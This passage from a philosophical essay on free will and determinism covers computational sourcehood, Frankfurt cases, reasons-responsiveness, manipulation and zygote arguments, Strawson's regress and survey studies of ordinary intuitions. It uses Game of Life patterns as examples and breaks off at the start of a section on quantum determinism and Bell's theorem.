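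Wolfram also suggests that people hold young children and animals less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, which makes the outcomes less free of their surroundings and underlying rules. But the result of any deterministic computation follows from its rules and input, no matter how sophisticated it is. People also don't hold storms responsible, although a storm may be as hard to predict without simulating each step as a brain is.

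### The cook and the computer in the safe

Krumm and Müller look for a feature of computation that bears on whether agents are free, not merely on why they look free. They imagine a cook named John, who can make thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he makes pho in memory of his travels in Vietnam. One night, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and load the data into a computer, which they lock in a safe. The computer correctly calculates that he will make the omelette.

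An earlier version of the paper, Krumm and Müller's *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), gives the story two endings. In one, the computer finishes half an hour before breakfast. In the other, it finishes after breakfast, and the scientists invite John to watch them open the safe. They tell him that the result depended only on his physical state the night before, and that his thoughts about his wife that morning therefore had no effect on his choice.

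Krumm and Müller argue that we should reach the same conclusion about John's freedom in both cases, so the speed of the computer cannot matter. This sets aside Lloyd's second result and much of what Wolfram says about shortcuts. They think it matters instead whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts. If it arrived at "omelette" by an unrelated method, John would have reason to worry that his thoughts were unnecessary. But perhaps every successful simulation must contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife and to what he felt. In that case, if we identify John with the organisation of his thoughts and feelings rather than with the particular matter in his apartment, the computer contained a second instance of John, and John was still the source of the choice. Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood.

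The scientists' remark is also mistaken for a simpler reason. John's state the night before led to the omelette through his thoughts that morning. If the computer simulated his brain step by step, it also reached the prediction in the safe by simulating those thoughts.

### Why the conjecture remains unproved

A universal machine can run any program from a description of it. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for a large class of programs, every universal machine has to simulate the program step by step on most inputs, passing through copies of the program's successive states. The universal machines in textbooks work this way. If the conjecture is true, all others must too, even very slow ones.

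It cannot hold for every program. A program might, for example, compute an enormous prime number, discard it and stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop immediately, with the same output. Krumm and Müller therefore exclude programs that are trivial or extremely wasteful, though they have no precise definition of the programs that remain.

A harder problem is to say what it means for one machine to contain copies of another's states. Their first idea was that some simple procedure should be able to read the simulated program's state from the state of the machine running it. They found two machines that cause trouble for this:

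- **The clock** ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at each step. After 500 steps, a reading procedure can count the marks and run any program for 500 steps itself. The clock would then count as simulating every program, although the reading procedure did all the work. Requiring the procedure to be fast does not exclude this, because a longer row of marks also gives it more time.
- **The encrypting machine** really does simulate programs step by step, but it scrambles nearly all of the simulated memory and unscrambles only the part it needs next. The key takes exponentially long to compute. A simple reading procedure would find no copy, even though the machine is using one.

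So the simplicity requirement admits the clock, which simulates nothing, and seems to exclude the encrypting machine, even though it simulates everything faithfully. The argument about the encrypting machine is informal and relies on several assumptions. Krumm and Müller finally propose that the reading procedure should preserve structure, so that similar states of the simulated program correspond to similar states of the machine running it. The clock fails this test under a simple measure of similarity, but they have no general definition of similarity, and the conjecture remains unproved.

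A proof of the conjecture would show that some processes cannot be reproduced without repeating them in all their relevant detail, but not which of those processes are agents. The conjecture is supposed to apply to a large class of programs, and most programs do not deliberate. Krumm and Müller avoid the term "free will" for this reason and leave praise and blame aside. The moral debate about whether an agent is the source of its actions also concerns where its desires came from, which computational sourcehood does not cover.

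### Azadi on autonomy and undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the bolder claim that any truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. Azadi defines an agent as autonomous if its internal states depend on more than its present input, its internal logic helps generate its actions, and it can read and change its surroundings.

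The argument starts from the claim that an autonomous agent that can pursue arbitrary goals must be able to run any program, using its surroundings as memory. We can then set it up to run any program and ask whether it will ever reach the state that marks the end of the run. A method that always answered correctly would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. So at least one question about the agent's future is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly for every starting state.

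The second step is sound, but the first shows only that we could choose rules that would make an agent of this kind run any program, not that every such agent has such rules. A cleaning robot that alternates between turning left and right when it hits a wall meets the definition fairly well. It stores its last turn in memory, its program selects the next one, and it changes the room by removing dirt. In a finite room, we can work out everything it will do. The unpredictability comes from the extra assumption about arbitrary goals.

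Azadi then tries to derive irreducibility from undecidability, using a definition that is far too strict. It requires the shortest description of a process's output, given the input, to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already describes the output given the input, and its length doesn't grow with the running time. A fixed program that runs for a billion steps on some input therefore cannot meet the definition on that input unless the program itself is about that long.

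The proof has another gap. An undecidable question about the agent's whole future does not by itself rule out quick predictions of particular steps. Even if we could quickly compute the agent's state at any given step, we might have to check infinitely many steps to learn that something never happens. Azadi also defines an agent as having computational sourcehood if every accurate predictor of it must preserve the essential features of the agent's internal organisation. This is the requirement that Krumm and Müller were trying to make precise, but Azadi does not prove that any agent meets it.

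### A robot that believes it is free

Manuel and Lenore Blum's definition of free will requires the ability to violate physics, so no machine has free will by that definition. Yet *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a robot that could exist in the Game of Life, feel free and rightly believe that it was free.

At each tick of a clock, many processors in the robot's long-term memory compete to place a small piece of information in its short-term memory. The winning piece goes out to all the processors at once, and the Blums count this broadcast as a conscious thought. When the robot has to choose a move in chess, the winning piece might be the question "Which move should I make?" Other processors respond with suggestions and possible consequences, until the robot settles on the move it rates highest. Most of this processing is unconscious,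 so a decision can seem to come from nowhere. But the robot knows that it has options, that it can evaluate them and that the decision comes from inside itself.

The Blums disagree with Lloyd about what produces the feeling of freedom. They accept that the robot does not know its decision before making it, but they attribute the feeling to the robot's recognition that it has choices and must keep computing to select one. This fits the choice between five and ten dollars better than Lloyd's account does, because someone may know that she will take the ten and still feel free to take the five.

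If free will means violating physics, the robot's belief that it has free will is false. The Blums' conclusion makes sense only if the robot believes something weaker, such as that its own evaluation will settle which move it makes. Human experience may involve more than that. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* describes the philosopher Terry Horgan's view that when you move your hand, you experience "source freedom", the sense that you yourself produce the movement and that your mental states do not simply cause it. If Horgan is right and the robot's experience were like ours, part of that experience would be false in a deterministic world.

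### Whether a predicting machine would threaten freedom

Aaronson cares more about what others could find out about an agent than about what the agent believes. He accepts a weak form of compatibilism, in which an agent can have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal mathematical laws. He rejects a strong form, in which the agent can have free will even if someone actually builds a machine that predicts all its choices, or gives accurate probabilities for them, and the agent can check the predictions afterwards.

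Aaronson is not reassured by the contrary device, because Alice could seal her prediction of Bob's action in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if she could do this reliably, Bob's view of himself would change as much as if he had known the predictions in advance.

He treats unpredictability as necessary for free will but not identical to it, much as one might treat intelligent behaviour as necessary for consciousness. If outsiders could completely predict a system in practice, he sees no reason to deny that they understood what made it work. He also thinks that a perfect predictor of you would be indistinguishable from a second copy of you. If such copies existed, you might travel to Mars by sending a scan of your brain, and someone would have to decide what to do with the original.

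Krumm and Müller draw a more comforting conclusion than Aaronson from a similar idea. Aaronson finds prediction disturbing because of the second John in the safe, but Krumm and Müller think that copy would show that nobody can predict John without reproducing him. The two views are compatible, because John's thoughts could be necessary to his choice of the omelette even if it troubled him that a machine could repeat them.

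Modest success at prediction does not worry Aaronson. In one experiment, researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, at least four seconds ahead, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, using only the pattern of their earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. He thinks 99% accuracy a full minute ahead would be very different.

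Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could reach that level. A predictor might be unable to gather enough information about a living brain without destroying it, partly because quantum physics does not allow perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. He is looking for unpredictability that would prevent an outsider from even assigning reliable probabilities, since ordinary randomness would not make anyone free.

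A player outside a Life grid faces no such obstacle, because the player can copy every cell. A pattern inside the grid can learn about another pattern only through what passes between them, and a glider used as a probe may destroy what it hits. Aaronson considers only predictors that obey the laws of the world they belong to, so a fully deterministic pattern might be unpredictable in something like his sense, even though a player outside the grid could predict it perfectly.

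Many people would call their actions free even if a computer in another room had predicted them days earlier, as long as they made the choices themselves. List's account supports this view because none of his three conditions (goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities and control by the agent's own intentions) concerns prediction. Even if a machine predicted Bob's action from the microstate of his brain, he would still have other options, provided his psychological state allowed more than one action.

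Determinism already rules out Bob acting otherwise with the past and the laws held fixed, so building the predictor doesn't change that either. But a working predictor would give Alice power over him. If she knew the highest price he would pay for a house, she could ask for exactly that, and he might pay it after careful thought and for good reasons of his own.

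## Whether a determined agent is the source of its choices

Bob might pay exactly the price Alice expected and still insist that the decision was his own, since he had weighed what the house was worth to him. He would be claiming to be the source of the decision, whether or not he could have refused. Many compatibilists think that being the source in this sense is enough for responsibility. Their critics answer that if conditions before Bob's birth settled what he would value and how he would weigh it, the decision did not really start with him.

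### Frankfurt's cases

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that it is false that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He calls this claim the principle of alternate possibilities, and practically everyone in the debate accepted it in the 1960s. He thinks the principle gets some of its appeal from cases of coercion. Someone who gives in to a terrible threat seems blameless and seems to have had no alternative, so we naturally suppose that he is blameless because he had no alternative.

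To test this, Frankfurt imagines a man who has decided to do something and is then threatened with a harsh penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, we excuse him. But suppose he acts only for his original reasons, even though the threat would have moved him if he had not already made up his mind. Frankfurt thinks he is then fully responsible, because fear did not lead him to act.

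A critic could say that either man was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not interfere unless he has to.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell what is coming, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other.
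3. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would make him decide in favour of it, by hypnosis, for instance, or by changing his brain directly.
4. Jones decides in favour for reasons of his own and performs the action. Black does nothing.

Jones was going to perform this action whatever happened. Yet everything went just as it would have without Black, so it would be odd to excuse Jones because of him. Frankfurt proposes a narrower principle, on which a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Without the word "only", the principle might still excuse everyone in a deterministic world, since whatever determined an action would also be part of the reason it happened.

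Frankfurt notes that a machine or a natural force could replace Black. In Life, another pattern could play Black's role. Suppose the pattern that can release a glider sends a copy of its scores to a second pattern, the watcher, which would turn on the first pattern's memory cell if not firing scored best. Firing scores best, so the first pattern turns the cell on by itself and the watcher sends nothing. If we deleted the watcher from the grid, the first pattern would go through the same steps and fire at the same moment.

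### The twitch and the decision

One objection is that Jones still has an alternative, because he might have shown the other sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this a "flicker" of an alternative, which the example moves to an earlier moment but does not remove. The paper also gives the usual reply, that such a sign is neither an action nor a decision. It is hard to see how the mere possibility of a different twitch could make Jones responsible for what he did on purpose.

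David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more serious objection about how the twitch is connected to the decision. If the twitch guarantees the decision, that step is deterministic, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the twitch only makes the decision likely, Jones could twitch and then decide the other way, so he does have an alternative. Frankfurt points out that earlier events need not have determined the twitch, but an incompatibilist can then say that any freedom Jones had came before the twitch.

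*Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example intended to escape this objection. One such example could use a backup that doesn't depend on a prior sign. A hidden process in Jones's brain could be set to produce the decision at noon unless he makes the same decision by himself at that moment. His own deliberation can then remain undetermined to the end, even though only one decision can result.

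No such example is possible in Life, where the rule determines every step of the pattern's deliberation. An incompatibilist can therefore accept everything in the story about the watcher and still deny that the pattern is responsible. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) argues that Frankfurt's examples do not establish that responsibility is consistent with determinism. At most, they show that determinism does not threaten responsibility by removing alternatives. It could still threaten responsibility through the way it produces the decision that a person actually makes.

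### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an account of the control that Jones has in a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. They imagine Sally driving a car with dual controls. She steers right and her instructor lets her, but he would have steered right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally lacks what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, because she cannot make the car go anywhere else. But she does guide it to the right, and they think this guidance control is enough for responsibility.

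To have guidance control, a person must act from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. We test whether it responds to reasons by keeping it the same and changing the reasons. A person acting from it must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand and, in at least one possible case, act on a good reason to do something else. An urge that no reason could overcome would fail this test. A mechanism becomes a person's own when they come to accept that they are a fair target of praise and blame for what it produces, usually while growing up.

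The watcher in Life shows that the result of a test depends on what we hold fixed. If we lower the score for firing and leave the watcher in place, the glider still leaves. If we lower the score but test only the mechanism that compares the scores, the pattern does not fire. Fischer and Ravizza need the second test, because the watcher did nothing in the actual case. That test requires a decision about what counts as part of the mechanism, and their theory gives no general rule for making it.

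Acting on a single good reason may also be too low a standard. Alfred Mele describes a man so afraid of going outside that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. His mechanism responds to one reason, but few people would blame him for missing a wedding.

If Fischer and Ravizza are right, an agent in a deterministic world could have enough control to deserve blame or praise without being able to do otherwise.

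### Agents made to order

Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), describes an agent who has all of this control and may still not seem free. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and complete state of her deterministic universe to work out that a zygote made from particular atoms in a woman called Mary will grow into a man called Ernie. In thirty years, Ernie will deliberate rationally, conclude that a certain action is best and perform it, causing the event. Diana makes the zygote and never interferes again, and everything happens as she planned.

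*Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) sets out the argument's two premises. The first is that Ernie is not free, and the second is that normal agents in a deterministic world are like him in every way that matters for free will. It follows that they are not free either. Mele does not fully commit to the argument, but it keeps him from endorsing compatibilism.

Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a man named White for his own advantage:

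- Neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
- Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, where the distant past and the laws of nature led to his selfish reasoning.

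In all four stories, Plum acts on a desire that he endorses, and he would respond to at least some reasons not to kill. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible when neuroscientists press the button, and that no difference between one story and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine the killing in every story. Others had used manipulation to argue against compatibilism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* credits Pereboom with showing how strong the argument is.

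Diana's plan is easy to restate in Life. A designer wants a pattern to compare its options and release a glider at step 1,000,000. The state of one cell at that step can depend on every cell in a square 2,000,001 cells wide at step 0, so she has to choose the pattern's surroundings too. She runs different starting grids for a million steps each and keeps one that does what she wants. Then she runs it again from the start without intervening.

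Suppose that someone else fills a grid by tossing a coin for each cell and, by coincidence, gets the same grid. The two histories match cell for cell at every step, so both patterns have the same scores, compare them in the same way and release the same glider. If freedom depends only on what happens inside the grid, either both patterns are free or neither is. Anyone who thinks only one is free must accept that a pattern's freedom can depend on how someone outside the grid chose its starting state.

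### Accepting that the designed agent is free

The philosopher Michael McKenna accepts that a designed agent can be free, provided it meets the compatibilist's conditions. In a 2008 reply to Pereboom, he suggests taking the stories in reverse, starting with the Plum who had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Whether that Plum is responsible is the question in dispute, so nobody can start by assuming that he isn't. If no difference between the stories matters, it should also be an open question whether Plum is responsible when neuroscientists press the button. McKenna only has to show that it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility, not prove that he has it.

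McKenna also thinks it is easy to picture a manipulated person as a puppet or as mentally damaged, though the Plum in these stories has ordinary attachments and doubts and can think about what he is doing. Pereboom answers that someone with an open mind about the ordinary Plum can learn from the manipulated one, because manipulation draws attention to causes we usually overlook.

In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer defends Ernie's responsibility by replacing the goddess with two ordinary parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks these intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible as an adult. The same reasoning applies to the two grids. It would be strange if a pattern lost its freedom because someone chose its starting grid deliberately, but would have kept it if the same person had drawn the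 same grid absentmindedly.

McKenna's view is harder to accept when neuroscientists intervene just before Plum acts than when Diana acts thirty years before Ernie does. But Fischer and Ravizza can treat these cases differently, because a process that neuroscientists install in Plum's brain just before he acts may not be his own mechanism, whereas Ernie has had thirty years to make his mechanism his own.

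### Causes and controllers

Other compatibilists agree that the designed agent is unfree but deny that ordinary determined agents are like him. One reason is Dennett's distinction between being caused to act and being controlled by another agent. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argues that a controller must want something and be able to steer the thing it controls towards that end, usually by watching what it does and correcting it. The past has no desires and makes no corrections, so it causes our actions without controlling them.

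Dennett made a related complaint about Sam Harris's book *Free Will*, which has a puppet theatre on its cover. In *The Marionette's Lament* (2014), Harris replies that he never compared determinism to a human puppeteer who overrides what people believe and want. He meant that chance and necessity move people as strings move a marionette. He thinks a psychopath is unlucky in his genes and experiences, and that hating him is irrational once we fully understand how he came to be as he is, though society may still have to lock him up. Harris can therefore accept Dennett's distinction without accepting that anyone deserves to suffer.

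The distinction clearly applies to neuroscientists with a button, but less clearly to Diana, who acts once and knows so much that she doesn't need to make corrections. Still, Ernie's action depends on her wishes. If she had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote, just as the designer in Life would have kept a different grid. This distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary determined person, whose actions don't depend on anyone's wishes in this way.

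This is a good reason to blame Diana as well, and Ernie might reasonably resent her for using him if he found out. But it does not explain why he would be any less responsible. If lightning had assembled the same zygote in the same place, he would have lived the same life and performed the same action for the same reasons. In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser also argues that ordinary determined agents differ from Ernie in relevant ways, but any such argument has to explain why the difference matters to Ernie's own control.

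Todd's *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* uses Diana to argue against a different claim, that Ernie is able to do otherwise. If she had given him this freedom, she ought to worry that he might not use it as she wishes, yet she is not at all nervous. Compatibilists can reply that being confident about what people will do does not show that they are unable to do otherwise. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order at the restaurant, but he could have ordered something else. But Diana knows more than Lloyd's wife did, because her knowledge includes everything that might have changed Ernie's mind. Todd thinks compatibilists about responsibility therefore have good reason to follow Frankfurt and reject the principle of alternate possibilities.

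Mickelson also concludes from the story that Ernie may be unfree because he did not create himself, rather than because of determinism. If so, nobody would have free will under any physical laws, since nobody creates themselves.

### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson has defended a similar conclusion since the 1980s. By "ultimate" responsibility he means the kind that could make it just to punish someone with eternal torment in hell. His argument can be put in five steps:

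1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, including what you value and how you weigh it.
2. To be ultimately responsible for the action, you must be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that led to it.
3. To be responsible for that, you must have chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons.
4. To choose for reasons, you must already have had values and principles by which to choose.
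5. You must be responsible for those as well, which requires an earlier choice from earlier principles, and so on without end.

No one can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that no one is ultimately responsible for anything. His argument does not assume determinism. Indeterministic laws would not help, because a person who gained a new value by chance would not have chosen it.

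Suppose a pattern in Life can rewrite the rule it uses to score its options. If it adopts rule $S_3$ because $S_3$ did best in a comparison, it must have made that comparison using an earlier rule, $S_2$. It may have chosen $S_2$ using $S_1$, and $S_1$ using $S_0$. But the pattern has existed for only finitely many steps, so the regress ends at a first rule that it did not choose, and every later rule depends partly on that one.

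Compatibilists usually reject the second step. We hold a driver responsible for a reckless turn without asking whether she created the impatience that led to it. It may be incoherent to demand that she be responsible for everything that contributed to her action. Strawson agrees that this kind of responsibility is incoherent, but thinks people believe in it anyway.

Robert Kane, a libertarian, tries to stop the regress at certain difficult choices. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked and must choose whether to help or hurry on. Kane thinks that if her efforts in both directions leave the outcome undetermined, she can make one set of her own reasons prevail and so partly form her character. Strawson can still ask why she tried as hard as she did to help.

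Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, accepts that some luck will remain. He thinks an undetermined agent gains an important kind of control over chance events in its decision-making through "recursive decisions", which change its own motives. On his view, free will comes in degrees because this control is always partial. The pattern that rewrites its scoring rule also makes recursive decisions, though it has no chance events to control. It is more of a source of its later actions than a pattern with a fixed rule is, even if it is not their ultimate source.

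### Caruso's scepticism

The philosopher Gregg Caruso thinks no one has free will, whether or not determinism is true, a position known as hard incompatibilism. By free will he means the control people would need to deserve blame or praise in Pereboom's basic sense. If determinism is true, factors beyond our control settle what we do, and if it is false, he thinks chance gives us no additional control.

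*Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026) discusses Caruso's new book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will*, which is about how people who accept that they lack free will can still have love and friendship and make good decisions. Caruso does not deny that people make choices. He doesn't oppose enforcing the law, but he rejects the idea that offenders deserve to suffer. In earlier work, he compared locking up dangerous offenders to quarantining people with an infectious disease, who have done nothing to deserve it. On this comparison, the restrictions should be no harsher than public safety requires, and the state should do more to prevent crime.

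Sean Carroll, the physicist who interviewed Caruso, found that they disagree mostly about terminology. A compatibilist who thinks people act for reasons but doubts that anyone deserves to suffer can agree with Caruso about nearly every practical question. Caruso disagrees more with compatibilists who think guidance control makes some wrongdoers deserve blame or punishment even if blaming or punishing them does no good.

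### Experiments on ordinary judgement

Both sides often claim that common sense supports them. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have tested this by describing a deterministic world to non-philosophers and asking whether anyone in it is free or responsible. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews the results.

Eddy Nahmias and colleagues began by giving short stories to undergraduates who had never studied free will. In one story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world twenty years before the birth of a man named Jeremy. It deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Other students read a version in which he saves a child. Most students thought such a computer was impossible, so the experimenters asked them to suppose it existed. In another story, the genes and different upbringings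 of identical twins, Fred and Barney, completely caused one to value money above everything and the other to value honesty.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different result with a story about Universe A, where past events completely cause everything that happens next. In the story, John decides to have French fries and, given everything before his decision, "it *had to happen*". Some participants answered a general question about people in that universe, while others read about Bill, who burns down his house to kill his wife and children. A second experiment compared tax fraud with sexual assault in a deterministic universe.

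| Deterministic story | Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | Is he blameworthy? | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | Is he praiseworthy? | 88% |
| Fred does something wrong | Does he deserve blame? | 60% |
| Barney does something right | Does he deserve praise? | 64% |
| Universe A, no particular person | Can anyone be fully morally responsible? | 14% |
| Universe A, Bill kills his family | Is he fully morally responsible? | 72% |
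| Mark cheats on his taxes | Is he fully morally responsible? | 23% |
| Bill sexually assaults a stranger | Is he fully morally responsible? | 64% |

The share who answered no to the general question may be 84%, as *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* reports, rather than 86%. Many later studies have found the same gap between general questions and concrete cases. Most participants in the United States (75%), India (72%), Colombia (68%) and Hong Kong (63%) also gave incompatibilist answers to the general question.

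Nichols and Knobe suggested that anger at people like Bill distorts judgement, and that people's calmer answers to the general question show what they really think. But patients with a form of dementia that weakens emotional reactions also held the wrongdoer responsible in concrete cases. A meta-analysis of 30 published and unpublished studies found that emotion had only a small effect.

Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries about sourcehood. Participants generally held a wrongdoer responsible even if he was not the ultimate source of his action or could not have done otherwise. American, European and Middle Eastern participants were more inclined to call someone free if he was the ultimate source, but being the source made little difference to Asian participants.

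### What people think determinism means

Nahmias and Dylan Murray thought that many apparent incompatibilists had misunderstood the stories, perhaps by assuming that in a deterministic world, events produce a person's actions by bypassing their thoughts. To test this, they asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". Among 249 participants, those who agreed more strongly gave lower ratings for free will and responsibility, with a correlation of about −0.73. Anyone who thinks that determinism makes decisions useless has a good reason to say that it rules out free will, but compatibilists would also say that people whose decisions had no effect would lack free will.

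David Rose and Shaun Nichols argued the reverse, that people may first judge that no one in the story is free and then conclude that decisions there have no effect. Murray and Nahmias later rewrote their stories to make clear that decisions do have effects. Agreement with the bypassing statements fell, and ratings of free will and responsibility rose. This supports the bypassing explanation, though bypassing does not seem to account for the whole difference between general and concrete stories.

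Knobe now thinks these answers reveal what people believe about human action. He reports in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that people say a determined person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but that a determined computer's output would depend on its data and code. They also think that someone in a deterministic world could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist it. If Knobe is right, many people would readily believe that the pattern in Life compares its options and acts on the result, but would deny that human beings could work that way.

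Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found the opposite mistake among apparent compatibilists. Using the supercomputer story, they asked how likely it was that Jeremy would do something other than what the computer predicted. The correct answer is zero. In the concrete stories, 79% of participants gave compatibilist answers about free will, but only 27% of all participants both gave such answers and put the chance at zero. In a later experiment with Universe A, 67% accepted at least one statement that contradicts determinism, such as that John had a slight chance of choosing differently. People who read chance into the story this way were more likely to hold its characters responsible, with a correlation of 0.70.

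Adam Feltz and colleagues suspected that some people would attribute free will to a person whatever the story said. Many participants did so even in a story where God's knowledge made it impossible for a man not to kill his wife. But when other researchers told participants that the man's thoughts played no part in causing the killing, most did not call him free or responsible.

Carstensen tried to remove both kinds of misunderstanding. His online sample of 158 people (average age about 31) read a deterministic story and an undetermined one, in either order. In the deterministic story, a man chooses French fries or decides to get married, and he would make the same decision every time if time were rewound to the moment before it. The story explicitly says that beliefs, desires and intentions cause people's decisions, but about half the participants took it to mean that mental states had no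 effect.

People said free will was possible in the deterministic world in 32% of all answers, and in 42% of the 50 that remained after Carstensen removed those based on a misunderstanding. Only 31 people understood both stories they read, and 20 of them (64.5%) thought free will was possible only in the undetermined world. Seven thought it was possible in both worlds, two in neither and two only in the deterministic world.

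Carstensen concludes that the ordinary concept of free will is incompatibilist and allows for chance. The careful checks make this result more informative than a majority among people who may have misread the story. But 31 people is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from everyone who understands such stories, the proportion of incompatibilists in that larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. And since the test excluded most participants, those who passed may not be typical.

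### How far these judgements can settle the dispute

Nahmias and his colleagues think that a philosophical theory that conflicts with ordinary judgements should explain why people make those judgements and why the judgements are mistaken. If most people who understood determinism found it compatible with free will, incompatibilists would need a good argument for a more demanding concept of free will. The experiments don't yet show which side has to defend its theory against ordinary judgements.

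Samuel Murray, who worked with Nadelhoffer on some of these experiments, doubts that most people have a settled view about determinism. In one study, a fair number agreed both that a person would act in a certain way no matter what and that he had at least a slight chance of choosing differently. Knobe replies in a discussion of his article that people may really have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but not worry about the conflict. Different wordings could then bring out different intuitions, and neither would be a mistake.

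People may also mean different things by "free". Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, in *Freedom From What?*, suggest that people who call a determined person free, or who call Jones free in a Frankfurt case, are thinking about freedom from constraint, not freedom from determination. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed the psychological research and found that people associate free will with uncoerced choice, but that the evidence about determinism was inconclusive. Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, gave 197 Americans stories in which factors outside a person's control, such as genes, brain function or advertising, shaped that person's behaviour. Most participants still thought the person had free will. But influences that shape behaviour need not determine it, so an incompatibilist could give the same answer.

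These findings matter for Harris's complaint that compatibilists have changed the subject. He compares them to people who tell believers in Atlantis that it exists and is really Sicily. If ordinary people mostly mean uncoerced choice by "free will", compatibilists have not changed the subject in this way. If they mostly mean the power to act differently given exactly the same past, Harris has a point, and compatibilists should say openly that they are proposing a better concept.

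Surveys cannot show whether anyone has either kind of freedom, or whether a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. A majority can be wrong, as it was when most people believed that the sun went around the earth. Someone who learns that 72% of participants held Bill fully responsible still has to decide whether it matters that Bill did not choose the character he acted from.

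## Free choice of experiments in deterministic theories of quantum physics

Determinism threatens free will, however it is defined, only if the laws of our own world are deterministic. Anyone can check that the rule of the Game of Life is deterministic. Physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, light and other very small things, is too, because it usually predicts only how often each measurement result will occur.

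### Chance in quantum mechanics

In textbook quantum mechanics, a system has a wave function, a mathematical object that changes deterministically until someone makes a measurement. The wave function then collapses at random to match one of the possible results. In spontaneous collapse models, collapses are also random, but they do not require a measurement.

Two well-known alternatives are deterministic. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions and the wave function guides them. Results look random only because nobody knows the exact positions. The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, removes the collapse, so every possible result occurs in some branch of the world. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) gives the example of a million quantum coins. In one branch they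 all land heads, but in far more branches the numbers of heads and tails are nearly equal. No experiment has settled which of these accounts is right, so determinism remains an open question.

If the laws do involve chance, people don't necessarily have more control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* says that even if determinism rules out free will, it is far from obvious how indeterminism would help. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* describes Maddy, who almost stays on a comfortable couch but gets up for a beer. According to the luck objection, if her mental states did not determine whether she would get up, she got up by luck.

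Suppose a random quantum event sets the memory cell of the working pattern in Life. If we run the same starting grid twice, the pattern may fire in one run and not in the other, even though it compares the same scores in the same way both times. Nothing the pattern does explains the difference. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, similarly argue that quantum randomness does not let people choose between futures, because human thought has no influence on the random result.

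Widerker and Schnall report in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* that libertarians usually reply that the luck objection begs the question. It assumes that a decision without a determining cause is a random occurrence, which libertarians deny. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved that undetermined decisions cannot be free. But libertarians still have to explain what an agent adds to the chance event, and quantum physics does not explain this.

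### Bell's theorem and the experimenter's settings

In 1964, John Bell published a theorem on whether hidden facts about particles could explain quantum results without any influence travelling faster than light. Physicists make an explicit assumption about free choice in this theorem.

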